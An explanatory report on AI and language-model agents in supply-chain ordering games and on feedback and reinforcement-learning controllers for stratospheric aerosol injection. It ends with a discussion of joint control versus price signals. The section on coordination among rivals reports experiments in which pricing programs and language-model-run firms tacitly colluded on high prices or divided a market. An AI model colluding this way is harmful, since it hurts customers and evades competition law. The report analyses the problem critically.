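Whether language models cause a bullwhip effect depends partly on the game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found a clear bullwhip effect, but steadier orders than in human teams. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models and found that retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as demand. The agents often ordered nothing for several weeks and then placed a large order, although the game charged no fixed fee that would make batches worthwhile. A textbook rule that kept updating its forecast also amplified variation in demand, about sixfold at the retailer.

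*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found no amplification in normal conditions. The agents were told how demand would vary, so they did not have to forecast it. Even so, their supply chains cost 4% to 77% more than chains run by a classical rule that orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed target. Chains run by a rule that Sterman had fitted to human players cost more than twice as much as those run by the classical rule. On this evidence, language models manage stock better than untrained people but no better than a formula that inventory managers have used for decades.

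### Agents that communicate

Sharing a little information usually helps. When Long and colleagues gave every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its fluctuations helped the weakest model a lot, but the stronger models did better with current demand alone.

Open conversation has a less certain effect. Amar gave agents a public message board, and they used most of their messages to share orders, stock levels and forecasts. The agents still amplified demand, but Amar ran no games without the board, so the board may have helped or hurt. The results also varied too much for fine comparisons. In two runs with the same model and demand, one supplier's amplification was 8 in one run and 134 in the other. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) reports a catastrophic failure among language-model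 agents in a supply chain built for cooperation.

Bargaining is harder for agents because each has something to hide. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models play a buyer, who knew what demand would be, and a seller, who did not. In 9,840 negotiations they reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and the deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains from trade. But they took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have needed little more than one, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how much the parties lost by waiting. The choice of model also affected how the two sides split the money, so a small supplier might do badly simply because its customer had bought a better model.

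### Typhoon Dolphin

In August 2026, Typhoon Dolphin closed container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo for about three days. The *Sourcing Journal*, a trade publication that Joo and colleagues cite, put the stranded cargo at 2.4 million standard containers. The closure is a useful test of the common argument that better prediction would prevent shortages, because forecasters can see a typhoon coming.

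Forecasting a port closure helps an importer only if there is time to move goods before the port closes. Official forecasts of a typhoon's track run about five days ahead, much less than a Pacific crossing takes. With that much notice, an American importer could hurry or reroute cargo already near the docks, but could not have a factory make more goods and ship them in time.

Joo and colleagues simulated a three-day closure under easier conditions. Their supply chain has an overseas factory, a port, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, and orders take four days to arrive. The first warning comes six days before the possible closure and puts its probability at 50%. The importer therefore has two days to place orders that will arrive in time. A later update raises the probability to 70% or lowers it to 30%, but by then new orders would arrive too late.

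The port normally handles four units a day, so a three-day closure keeps 12 units from reaching the importer, and a 50% chance of closure means an expected loss of 6. The best response that Joo and colleagues found was to raise the importer's target by only half the expected loss. This saved 6.3 cost units on average, about 11% of what the typhoon was expected to cost a chain with no warning. When all four firms stocked up, the warning raised costs at every size of response the researchers tried, because the wholesaler and retailer pulled stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it.

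The language models then received the same warnings. Three of the four ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a chain that covered the expected loss. Even the retailers and wholesalers, which the port does not supply directly, stocked up. The results below come from ten patterns of customer demand.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
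|---|---|---|
| Fixed-target rule, half-size response | 593 | −8 |
| Rule fitted to human players | 1,284 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet are large enough to rule out chance. Sonnet's agents kept placing extra orders while the port was closed. The wholesaler's orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled because the reopened port could release only five units a day. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting with one set of instructions, so they may do better with other settings or instructions.

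A more accurate forecast would not have changed much. Joo and colleagues repeated the simulation for the classical rule in eight other settings, including updates that were right 80% or 90% of the time, and the best response never saved more than 14.2 cost units. The long wait for deliveries limits what a firm can do with a forecast. A firm with spare stock or a second port is less exposed whether or not it predicts the storm.

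Warnings can also make a shortage worse by encouraging hoarding. Joo and colleagues cite a simulation of drug shortages in which early alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers, while total supply barely changed.

### What companies have automated

Companies have mostly automated particular decisions, and much of that automation is older than today's language models. In 2021 Walmart began testing a Pactum chatbot on small suppliers that its buyers had no time to negotiate with. The chatbot could agree terms within limits Walmart set, so it was autonomous over a narrow range. In the 2010s Amazon handed much of its forecasting and stock ordering to software, an effort staff called "hands off the wheel". People could still step in, so this was supervised operation. UPS's routing program, ORION, works out the order of a driver's stops, but it is closer to an advisory tool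 because the driver can depart from the route.

Long and colleagues say that most uses of language models in supply chains are still single tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock. In a Microsoft research project built on an MIT test system, several agents coordinate forecasting, stock and restocking. Microsoft reports savings of up to 40%, but lists the agents' unpredictable behaviour as the project's main challenge.

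### Coordination among rivals

All three of those companies automated decisions for their own business. Competition law allows a firm to use a single program to order for all its warehouses, and it usually allows a retailer to share sales data with its suppliers. But in the United States and the European Union, it forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or dividing up customers.

Pricing software complicates this rule because it can keep prices high without any agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which learning programs push prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

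Suppose two suppliers each earn $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day, but the rival then cuts its own price and both earn $4 a day from then on. If d is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, keeping the high price pays when

10 / (1 − d) ≥ 18 + 4d / (1 − d)

which holds when d is at least 0.57. Patient firms can therefore keep prices high without ever speaking to each other. Fast software makes this easier. A dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, and a program that checks rivals' prices every hour can punish a price cut before it has earned much.

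Experiments have produced this behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews studies in which simple learning programs that could not communicate settled on high prices, and one in which firms run by language models divided a market between them. It also describes platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the customer's expense. By contrast, a keyword search found no offers of side payments from Amar's agents. But the search could have missed a subtle offer, and Amar had banned such deals and told the agents that the game recorded violations.

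Those high prices may not hold among firms that use different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, while real competitors may use different ones. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) found that, in a simulated supply chain, reinforcement-learning agents that shared one policy charged significantly more than agents with separate policies. This is only indirect evidence about rivals, because the agents were buyers and sellers in the same chain.

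Regulators have already taken legal action over shared pricing software outside supply chains. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave the program private data and used its recommendations to align their rents.

The same concern would apply to the most successful training method in the Beer Game. Long and colleagues' best agents learned from the costs of every firm in the chain. This is harmless when the firms are a factory and its customers, but if two competing wholesalers shared such a model, it would learn from the private costs of both and then place orders or set prices for each.

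## Climate engineering as a feedback-control problem

Climate engineering suits central control much better than supply chains do, because one fleet of aircraft could in principle cool the whole planet, while thousands of firms steer a supply chain, each towards its own target. Researchers have designed controllers for climate engineering for more than a decade, but so far only for simulated climates.

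### Two ways to reflect sunlight

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the method scientists understand best. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The gas turns into tiny sulphate particles, which scatter some sunlight back to space. These particles can last for a few years in the stratosphere, whereas rain washes them out of the lower atmosphere within weeks.

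Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the Earth's surface by 0.2 to 0.6 °C over the following year, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). *The Engineering of Climate Engineering* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019) estimated that reflecting 1% more sunlight would more than offset the heating from all the carbon dioxide people had emitted by then.

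A volcanic eruption releases its gas in a single pulse, whereas aircraft would have to keep releasing it. New gas would condense on particles already in the air, and these would grow, reflect less light per tonne and fall out sooner. Doubling the injection would therefore produce less than twice the cooling, though scientists are unsure how much less. The particles also warm the stratosphere and promote reactions that destroy ozone. They don't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and a sudden halt would risk termination shock, a rapid rise in temperature.

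In marine cloud brightening, ships or barges spray sea salt into low clouds, where each grain can seed a droplet. The same water then forms more and smaller droplets, which makes the cloud whiter. The salt lasts only about a week, so an operator could adjust the effect quickly and region by region. But spraying can also make a cloud dissipate as rain, which would let more sunlight through. MacMartin and Kravitz consider the method less certain to work than aerosol injection.

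### Outdoors in late 2026

Almost all research on aerosol injection takes place in laboratories and computer models. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds five outdoor experiments through a £56.8 million programme. Only one had taken place by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. A team in northern Canada pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in winter to thicken it.

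None of the five experiments will release particles into the stratosphere. One will send milligrams of mineral dust up in a container on a glider and bring all of it back for analysis. Two will spray seawater to brighten clouds. One of these will take place over the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian researchers have tested the method since 2016, and the other in Britain, where spraying will not begin before 2028. Another experiment will electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a tennis court in the winter of 2027–28, if ARIA approves it.

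Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. By its own count it has released 213 balloons, according to the German broadcaster DW. In 2025 it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of the gas, compared with the millions of tons released by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

The second company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million to develop particles of silica and calcium carbonate. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reported that the company planned to start tests in April 2026 inside a modified plane, which would fly at about 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and mix it with the particles on board. Poulin could not establish whether Stardust had done any outdoor tests.

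Opposition has stopped other projects. Harvard researchers wanted to release chalk-like particles from a balloon. They abandoned a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test of sea-salt sprayers. A British plan to pump water up a one-kilometre hose was cancelled in 2012, but SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* attributes this to the discovery that two of the researchers held a patent on related technology.

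Interest in climate engineering is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately altering the climate, Heatmap News reported in *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). But no outdoor project is large enough to change the global temperature, so a controller would have nothing to measure or correct.

### Feedback on an energy balance

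The simplest model of the problem is an energy balance:

C dT/dt = F − λT − G

Here T is how many degrees the Earth is above its target temperature, and C is the Earth's heat capacity. F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, in watts per square metre, and G is the heating that aerosols remove. The term λT is the extra heat that a warmer Earth radiates to space.

In *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control*, MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues used a fuller version in which heat also seeps into the deep ocean. They took F as 3.7 for a doubling of carbon dioxide and found that a λ of 1.2 best matched a full climate model. With no aerosols, warming stops when λT equals F, at T = 3.7 / 1.2, or about 3.1 °C.

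A planner using prediction-only control would send up enough aerosol to make G equal 3.7. If the particles reflected a quarter less sunlight than expected, G would be about 2.8 and the Earth would settle almost 0.8 °C above target.

Proportional feedback sets the aerosol cooling to G = kT, where T is the warming above the target, so a warmer Earth gets more aerosol. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3.7 W/m² of forcing and the Earth sheds an extra 1.2 W/m² for each degree of warming. With k = 5 W/m² per °C, the temperature settles where 3.7 = (1.2 + 5)T, at about 0.6 °C above the target. Some warming remains because the aerosol cooling would fall to zero if T did. A heater under proportional control leaves a cold room slightly below its set temperature for the same reason.

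As in the room, adding up the error over time and correcting for the total removes it. Engineers call the added part an integral term:

G = kT + m × (the sum of T over time)

If m is 1, the sum levels off at 3.7 degree-years, which supplies the 3.7 watts needed. The planner no longer has to know how well the particles reflect light, because if they are a quarter weaker than expected, the sum grows until there are enough particles.

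As with the shower, delay limits how strongly the controller can respond. Suppose C is equivalent to about 50 metres of seawater. For proportional feedback alone, the energy balance gives these results:

| Strength of response, k | Warming that remains | Longest delay before swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 °C | 9.7 years |
| 5 | 0.6 °C | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 0.3 °C | 1.2 years |

The delay includes the time people spend averaging measurements and agreeing on what to do. MacMartin and colleagues estimate that a controller that acts every two years, using the average of the previous two years, has an effective delay of about two years.

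Natural variation causes a further problem. A year can be warm because of El Niño, a temporary warming of the Pacific, and a controller that sees only the temperature responds as if greenhouse gases had caused it. By the time the extra aerosol takes effect, El Niño may have passed, and the aerosol makes a cool year cooler. Control engineers call the underlying rule the waterbed effect. If S is the size of temperature swings with feedback divided by their size without it, then across all frequencies ω

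∫ log |S(ω)| dω = 0

so a controller that damps slow swings must amplify some faster ones.

MacMartin and colleagues calculated how much limiting the amplification of natural climate swings slows a controller's correction of errors. A controller that acts every year and amplifies no swing by more than 20% needs at least 3.4 years to remove nearly two-thirds of an error, and one that acts every two years needs at least 6.3. Lowering the limit to 10% raises these times to 6.7 and 11 years. Results from a full climate model largely matched their predictions.

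Feedback works better than a plan calculated in advance when knowledge of the climate is incomplete. If the Earth were twice as sensitive to aerosols as engineers believed, the controller would still reach its target, but at a different speed. MacMartin and Kravitz describe a blind test in which researchers designed a controller on one climate model and ran it on another. The controller held the target temperature, while a precalculated plan missed it.

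### Four latitudes and three temperatures

The standard controller has three targets: the average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. It includes the second because the tropical rain belts shift if one hemisphere cools more than the other. It includes the third because an even reduction in sunlight cools the tropics too much and the poles too little.

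Each is a weighted average of temperature over the Earth's surface. For the first, every place counts equally. For the second, the weight at latitude ψ is sin ψ, which is positive in the north and negative in the south. For the third, it is

½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

which is negative within about 35° of the equator and positive nearer the poles. This measure rises when the poles warm more than the tropics.

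The controller can influence all three because the latitude of injection affects where the particles end up. High-altitude winds carry them towards the nearer pole, and most stay in the hemisphere where they started. Injecting at 15° north and 15° south makes a fairly even layer. Injecting at 15° and 30° north makes the layer thicker in the northern hemisphere, and injecting at 30° north and 30° south makes it thicker away from the equator.

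Once a year, the controller compares the three temperatures with their targets. It starts from a prediction of how much aerosol each pattern needs, then adds a proportional and an integral correction. It sets the even layer first, because only that layer has much effect on the average temperature. Next it sets the north–south tilt, allowing for the even layer's effect on the hemispheres, and then the balance between equator and poles. Finally it converts the result into tonnes of sulphur dioxide to inject at 30° south, 15° south, 15° north and 30° north.

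The controller uses no machine learning, and each of its three loops has two settings. Even so, in the GLENS simulations, a controller of this kind held all three measures at their 2020 values while emissions stayed high. A later set of simulations, ARISE, used feedback to keep warming near 1.5 °C. But meeting these targets did not restore the old climate everywhere. Poulin reports severe regional changes in rainfall and temperature in GLENS, and a possible patch of warming over the North Atlantic in ARISE.

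### Reinforcement learning

Engineers have to work out by hand how each injection pattern affects each target, and this gets harder as the number of targets grows. Reinforcement learning could replace much of that work with trial and error. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed a program that would choose one of ten aerosol levels in each of 73 latitude bands every year, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations each year. The paper did not report a trained program.

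*Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, by Quan, Koll and colleagues, presented the first working example in December 2025. The paper used an older, simplified climate model, in which suddenly doubling carbon dioxide caused 2.67 °C of warming over 30 years. Each month, a neural network received maps of the changes in temperature and net rainfall (rain minus evaporation) and set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands.

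The score for each month was

−√[(a / a₀)² + (b / b₀)²]

where a is the average error in temperature across latitudes and b is the average error in net rainfall. The values a₀ and b₀ are the same errors in the warmed climate without aerosols. A perfect month scores 0, and a month as bad as the untreated climate on both counts scores about −1.4. Quan and colleagues averaged the climate over five years before scoring it, so that the program would not gain by suppressing ordinary variation.

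Each training episode lasted 30 simulated years, or 360 monthly decisions, before the model reset. The network began with random doses and scored about −400. Its best score, −99 (−0.28 a month), came after 34 episodes, or just over a thousand simulated years. The best uniform, constant aerosol layer scored −124 (−0.34 a month). The network did better than that layer on both temperature and net rainfall, but it still left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm.

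That result is for a program that starts cooling as soon as carbon dioxide doubles. In a second task, it started about five years later, when the Earth was already 1.5 °C too warm. It began with almost 50% more aerosol than it needed in the long run, then cut back over ten years. In a third task, scored only on tropical temperature, it again learned to start with a heavy dose.

Cooling the Earth quickly to a target temperature takes a larger dose than keeping it there. Holding it at 1.5 °C above target takes 3.7 − 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.9 watts per square metre of cooling. Lowering the temperature by half a degree a year takes another 3.5, because the ocean has to give up the heat it has stored, which brings the total to 5.4. Once the Earth reaches its target, 3.7 is enough. Quan and colleagues warn that the later people start, the more reason they have to begin with a heavy dose, when they know least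 about its effects.

The result shows that reinforcement learning can work on this problem, but not that it beats existing methods. Quan and colleagues compared their program with a constant layer, not with the standard feedback controller. They also trained and tested it on the same carbon dioxide pathway. In the first two tasks, the remaining errors were close to natural variation, so no controller could have done much better.

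The program also set the aerosol layer directly, whereas real aircraft could only release gas, which winds would then spread. The model's particles stayed the same size, and its ocean had no currents. Reflective, a research non-profit, has proposed running the same scenario twice, once with a fixed aerosol layer and once with simulated injections, to see how much setting the layer directly affects the results.

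### When climate models disagree

The best latitudes for injecting aerosols into the stratosphere differ between climate models. In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) searched for these latitudes in an American model, CESM, and a British one, UKESM. The best latitudes were low in CESM and high in UKESM.

The two models disagreed mainly about where greenhouse gases warm the Earth, and less about the effects of the aerosols, so better research on aerosols alone would not settle where to inject them. Brody and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink during a real deployment, as measurements come in. They also found that injecting at 15° and 60° in both hemispheres was a compromise that worked reasonably well in both models. Training a learning program in only one of the models would not direct it toward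 a strategy that works in both.

Training on many models would help, but it takes a lot of computing. Quan and colleagues estimate that repeating their training on one state-of-the-art model would take about two months on 2,000 processors. An emulator could greatly reduce the computing needed. One model needed 15 hours to simulate a year, and Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to replace it with a neural network that would take milliseconds.

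Emulators for this purpose are still at an early stage. *AI for Safe Climate Cooling* (Roesch, Bommer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting NeuralGCM, which combines the physics of the atmosphere with machine learning. It also proposes using tools that trace which inputs led to a prediction, so that experts could spot physics the emulator had learned wrongly. The team has not yet reported results. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* lists emulators of the surface climate as work still to do, and allows one to two years for it.

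An emulator's errors could matter more in training than in forecasting, because reinforcement learning searches for actions that score well, which can include ones whose harm the emulator fails to predict. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold therefore planned to check any finished strategy in a full climate model. The grid emulators that produced cheap but overloaded power flows needed the same kind of check.

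### How much of the climate a controller could hold

A controller needs at least one independent adjustment for each quantity it has to hold at a target. Suppose two regions are each 1 °C too warm, and a tonne of aerosol injected at one site cools the first by 1 °C and the second by 0.5 °C. One tonne brings the first region to its target but leaves the second 0.5 °C too warm, while two tonnes correct the second but make the first 1 °C too cold. Adding a second injection site with a different pattern of cooling could bring both regions to their target temperatures, but controlling rainfall in both regions as well would require two more independent adjustments.

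Adding injection sites soon stops helping, because winds mix the particles. Injecting at 15° north has almost the same effect as injecting at 16° north, so the two hardly count as separate controls. Changing the season, height or type of particle may add a few more controls. In 2019 MacMartin and Kravitz estimated that a controller could manage "at least 3" things, and they were fairly sure the number was below 100.

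The number of climate objectives that an algorithm has been shown to control at once has not risen since. Quan and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no algorithm had controlled more than three. Their own program scored temperature and net rainfall at every latitude, but combined them into a single number instead of holding each at a target. In August 2026 Brody and colleagues proposed using their four latitudes to compare strategies with three independent adjustments. The upper limit of 100 is still an expert judgement, and people care about more than 100 things, from monsoons to harvests in each country.

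Some goals also conflict for physical reasons, and extra controls may not resolve these conflicts. Carbon dioxide makes the atmosphere more stable, which reduces rainfall even when aerosols hold the temperature steady. An international comparison of climate models found that reflecting sunlight could limit warming but could not control both temperature and rainfall.

Controlling rainfall region by region is harder still, because scientists often do not know whether an aerosol injection would increase or decrease it. Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 Simulations*, found that two models disagreed about rainfall over tropical land even without aerosol injection. Feedback can correct a wrong estimate of an effect's size, but not of its direction. If a controller adds aerosol to end a drought and the aerosol makes the region drier, the controller will add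 more.

Measuring a region's response could also take decades. Suppose its yearly rainfall typically varies by 15% and aerosols reduce the average by 5%. The uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 36 years for the change to be twice the uncertainty. Global temperature varies much less from year to year, which is one reason the standard controller uses broad averages.

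MacMartin and Kravitz suggest two loops to avoid some of the wait. A fast loop would measure the aerosol layer and keep it in the intended pattern. Instruments can observe the layer clearly, and it responds within about a year. A slow loop would adjust the intended pattern as evidence about the climate built up. This would allow earlier correction of mistakes about how particles grow and spread, but it would not make changes in rainfall easier to detect.

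Nobody can test the whole system before using it, because an experiment large enough to show how the climate responds would already be climate engineering. Reflective estimates that small outdoor experiments would take four to eight years and remove about a quarter of the uncertainty about how well the aerosols cool. A larger study of how particles spread around the world would raise the total reduction to about two-thirds. In the next phase of Reflective's plan, cooling has already begun, and researchers compare the effects with their predictions.

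The lack of a full test is a particular problem for learned controllers. Engineers can calculate how much delay a proportional controller will tolerate, as in the table above, but reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee. Quan and colleagues' method stayed stable in 21 versions of a simple energy-balance model and then in their climate model. That result is encouraging but covers only those cases. A neural network's strategy can also be hard to understand, so an operator might not be able to tell an unusual but sound dose from a mistake.

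The reinforcement-learning program discovered the heavy early dose by trial and error, and Quan and colleagues then reproduced the strategy with a one-line energy balance. Engineers could write a rule like that into a conventional controller and test it in several climate models, which may be safer than putting the neural network in charge of aircraft.

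## Whether one system could run all three

Electricity grids already have central controllers, supply chains mostly do without them, and climate engineering would probably need one, but this doesn't determine whether a single system should run all three. The case for joint control rests on four claims: energy, goods and the climate affect one another; separate controllers ignore those effects; AI could gather the necessary information and compute a joint solution; and the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. There is good evidence that the three affect one another, but nobody seems to have measured the benefits of controlling them jointly.

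### How strongly the domains affect one another

Reflecting sunlight leaves less of it for solar power. *Solar radiation modification challenges decarbonization with renewable solar energy* (Baur, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) compared three simulated versions of the 2090s: one with moderate emissions, one with very high emissions, and one with the same very high emissions plus enough stratospheric aerosol to lower the temperature to roughly the moderate level. Solar panels could produce 4.1% less in the aerosol world than in the moderate-emissions world, but only 1.4% less than in the high-emissions world without aerosols. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a government that has already failed to cut emissions and is deciding whether to add aerosols. Plants that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight lost nearly 8% in both comparisons, because they need direct light and the particles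 scatter it.

The effect on the cost of electricity may be smaller still. Kebrich, Kamp and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems*, modelled the injection of 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, enough to cool the Earth by about 2 °C. They designed the cheapest fully renewable energy system for each of 28 regions, with and without the injection. Yearly solar output fell by 0.25% in the tropics and by up to 4% further north, and northern Europe lost up to 12% in summer. But the total cost of each system changed by only −0.25% to +0.5%, because most regions could shift slightly towards wind, transmission and short-term storage.

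Mexico was the exception. Its solar output fell by only 0.5% and its costs rose by 0.5%, yet the cheapest design had 165% more battery capacity and 12% less wind power. Several designs probably cost about the same there, since the design changed so much while the cost hardly moved.

Kebrich and colleagues changed only the sunlight and left wind and rivers as they were. Research on how dimming would affect renewable energy is still at an early stage, according to *Renewable Energy in a Climate-Changed, Solar-Radiation-Modified World*, a review by Kumler, Kravitz and colleagues. Hydropower depends on rainfall, and in one simulation of a Malaysian river basin, aerosols reduced the river's flow in dry months, according to the Degrees Initiative's *Tropical hydro-climatic responses to global warming and solar radiation modification*. But climate models give different results for rainfall over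 tropical land, so a joint controller might not be able to predict whether hydropower would rise or fall.

Air pollution already reduces solar output by more than these models predict deliberate dimming would. According to Power Systems Design's *Coal Pollution is Cutting Solar Power Output, Study Finds* (2026), researchers at Oxford and University College London mapped more than 140,000 solar installations and estimated how much output they lose to particles in the air. China lost 7.7% of its solar output this way in 2023, according to pv Europe, and about 29% of that loss came from coal-fired power stations. The losses had fallen by 1.4% a year over the previous decade because China tightened its pollution standards, which did not require running coal and solar power as one system.

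Freight depends on the weather too, as when Typhoon Dolphin closed two Chinese ports. In 2023 a drought lowered the lake that feeds the Panama Canal. The canal's operator cut daily crossings from about 36 to 24 or fewer, and stopped generating hydropower at the lake's dam to save water for ships. It could weigh freight against electricity directly because it runs both the canal and the dam, but this joint control of two domains covered only one lake.

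Many of these effects run mainly in one direction. A typhoon delays ships without being affected by them. Aerosols reduce the output of solar panels within a year, while the panels affect the need for aerosols only over decades, by replacing fossil fuels. When an effect runs one way, the controller of the affected system mostly needs a forecast. A grid planner who knows how much aerosol to expect next year can build for it without having any say in the amount.

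### Cavraro's two loops

*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) sets out the most explicit design for joint control. It treats human society and the Earth as one system with two control loops, one inside the other. The slow outer loop runs every few months or years. It measures variables such as carbon in the air and world economic output, then calculates the best settings for a carbon tax, investment in renewable energy or the amount of aerosol, for example. The fast inner loop gets the actuators, which include aircraft and policymakers, to deliver those settings.

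The outer loop chooses its settings u to minimise

J(x₁, u₁) + J(x₂, u₂) + … + J(x_T, u_T)

where x is the state of the world at each step and J is the objective function. A model f predicts the next state from the current state and settings, and constraints can cap the temperature or protect access to food and water. The controller plans T steps ahead but carries out only the first. Then it measures the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control.

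Cavraro wants feedback because the existing models disagree. Governments and researchers plan for climate change with integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. Cavraro's paper gives the energy mixes that three of these models produced for the same scenario, in which social and economic trends continue much as before. The figures are rounded to whole exajoules (one exajoule is about 278 billion kilowatt-hours).

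| Model | Coal | Oil | Gas | Nuclear | Biomass | Other renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCAM | 431 | 350 | 210 | 62 | 109 | 87 |
| IMAGE | 510 | 181 | 215 | 12 | 117 | 123 |
| WITCH | 235 | 360 | 302 | 42 | 137 | 203 |

IMAGE has more than twice as much coal as WITCH, and GCAM has five times as much nuclear power as IMAGE. A planner who picked one model and followed its plan for decades would be relying heavily on that model being right.

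Cavraro tested the idea on a world with three variables: excess carbon in the air, world economic output and accumulated know-how in renewable energy. The controller could adjust the growth rate of the economy and the level of know-how at which renewables become as cheap as fossil fuels. Subsidies or a carbon tax can change that level. Some of the numbers in the controller's model were wrong by up to 20%. A plan calculated in advance left too much carbon in the air and ran about five years behind the target. With a measurement every two years, the feedback controller kept to the target after an initial period, though it had to take more drastic action.

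This test fairly shows that feedback can correct for wrong numbers, but the three models in the table also differ in how they represent the world. Feedback can show whether carbon is falling on schedule, but not whether a different energy mix would have been cheaper, because we can't rerun the world to compare. The test also contains no grid or supply chain, and it treats the growth rate of the world economy as something a controller can set. Cavraro acknowledges that global control may be hard because countries have different priorities, and also offers a local example, cooling the water over the Great Barrier Reef.

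### A shared price instead of a shared controller

Separate controllers don't have to ignore their effects on one another. Suppose a power company and a shipping company must together cut emissions by 30 tonnes. Cutting x tonnes costs the power company x² dollars, and cutting y tonnes costs the shipping company 2y² dollars. A joint controller that knew both formulas would minimise

x² + 2y², with x + y = 30

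The total cost is lowest when the last tonne costs both companies the same, so 2x = 4y. The power company cuts 20 tonnes and the shipping company cuts 10, for a total of $600. Splitting the cuts equally would cost $675.

At that point the last tonne cut costs $40 at either company, which is the shadow price of the 30-tonne target. Now suppose there is no joint controller, and a government pays each company $40 for every tonne it cuts. The power company keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost more than $40, which happens at 20 tonnes. The shipping company stops at 10. Each makes the same cut the joint controller would have chosen, without knowing the other's costs.

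The government doesn't need to know their costs either, because it can find the price by trial and error. At $30 the companies cut 22.5 tonnes between them, which is too little, and at $50 they cut 37.5, which is too much. At $40 they cut exactly 30 tonnes.

A price can also account for harm that one domain does to another. If each tonne of aerosol costs the owners of solar farms $50 in lost output, a government can charge the operator releasing it $50 a tonne, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The operator then has a reason to take the solar farms into account without having to model them.

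### Where prices fail

Prices work less well when a choice is all or nothing. Suppose the shipping company can cut emissions only by buying a new ship, which costs $500 and saves 20 tonnes. The best plan is to buy the ship and have the power company cut the other 10 tonnes, for $600 in total. No single price produces that plan. At $20 a tonne, the power company cuts the right amount, but the ship earns only $400, so the shipping company won't buy it. At $25, the ship breaks even, but the power company cuts 12.5 tonnes, and the total cost rises to $656. Grid operators have this problem with power stations that are expensive to start, and many pay those stations extra on top of the market price.

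Companies can also lie to a planner about their costs. If the shipping company reports 4y² instead of 2y², the planner tells it to cut 6 tonnes instead of 10. Its true cost falls from $200 to $72, while the combined cost for both companies rises to $648. Setting a price makes such reports unnecessary, but a large company can still manipulate the price. By cutting only 7.5 tonnes, the shipping company would force the government to pay $45 a tonne, and its profit would rise from $200 to $225.

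Economists have designed payment rules that give participants a financial reason to report honestly. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes one family, Groves mechanisms, in which each participant's payment depends on how its report affects everyone else. These mechanisms work only under particular assumptions about what the participants want.

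Some things have no price because nobody can trade them. A farmer can't sell next year's monsoon, and people born in 2080 can't bid for a cooler climate. Somebody would have to choose a price on their behalf.

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI, called Max, that does this for a whole economy. Parson argues that even with unlimited computing power, Max would do badly if it gave production orders, because the people who carry them out have interests of their own. This problem crippled earlier planned economies. Parson's preferred version leaves markets in place and adds a tax or subsidy to each price to account for pollution and other harms that market prices leave out, so a planetary version of Max would mostly act by changing tax rates.

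Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that Parson and other advocates of AI planning overlook how property, prices and profit generate information. The objection is weaker against Max than against the other proposals, because Max starts from market prices. Max's corrections would still require a lot of data about harms that no market measures, and Parson doesn't assume this data would be easy to get.

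### The calculation debate

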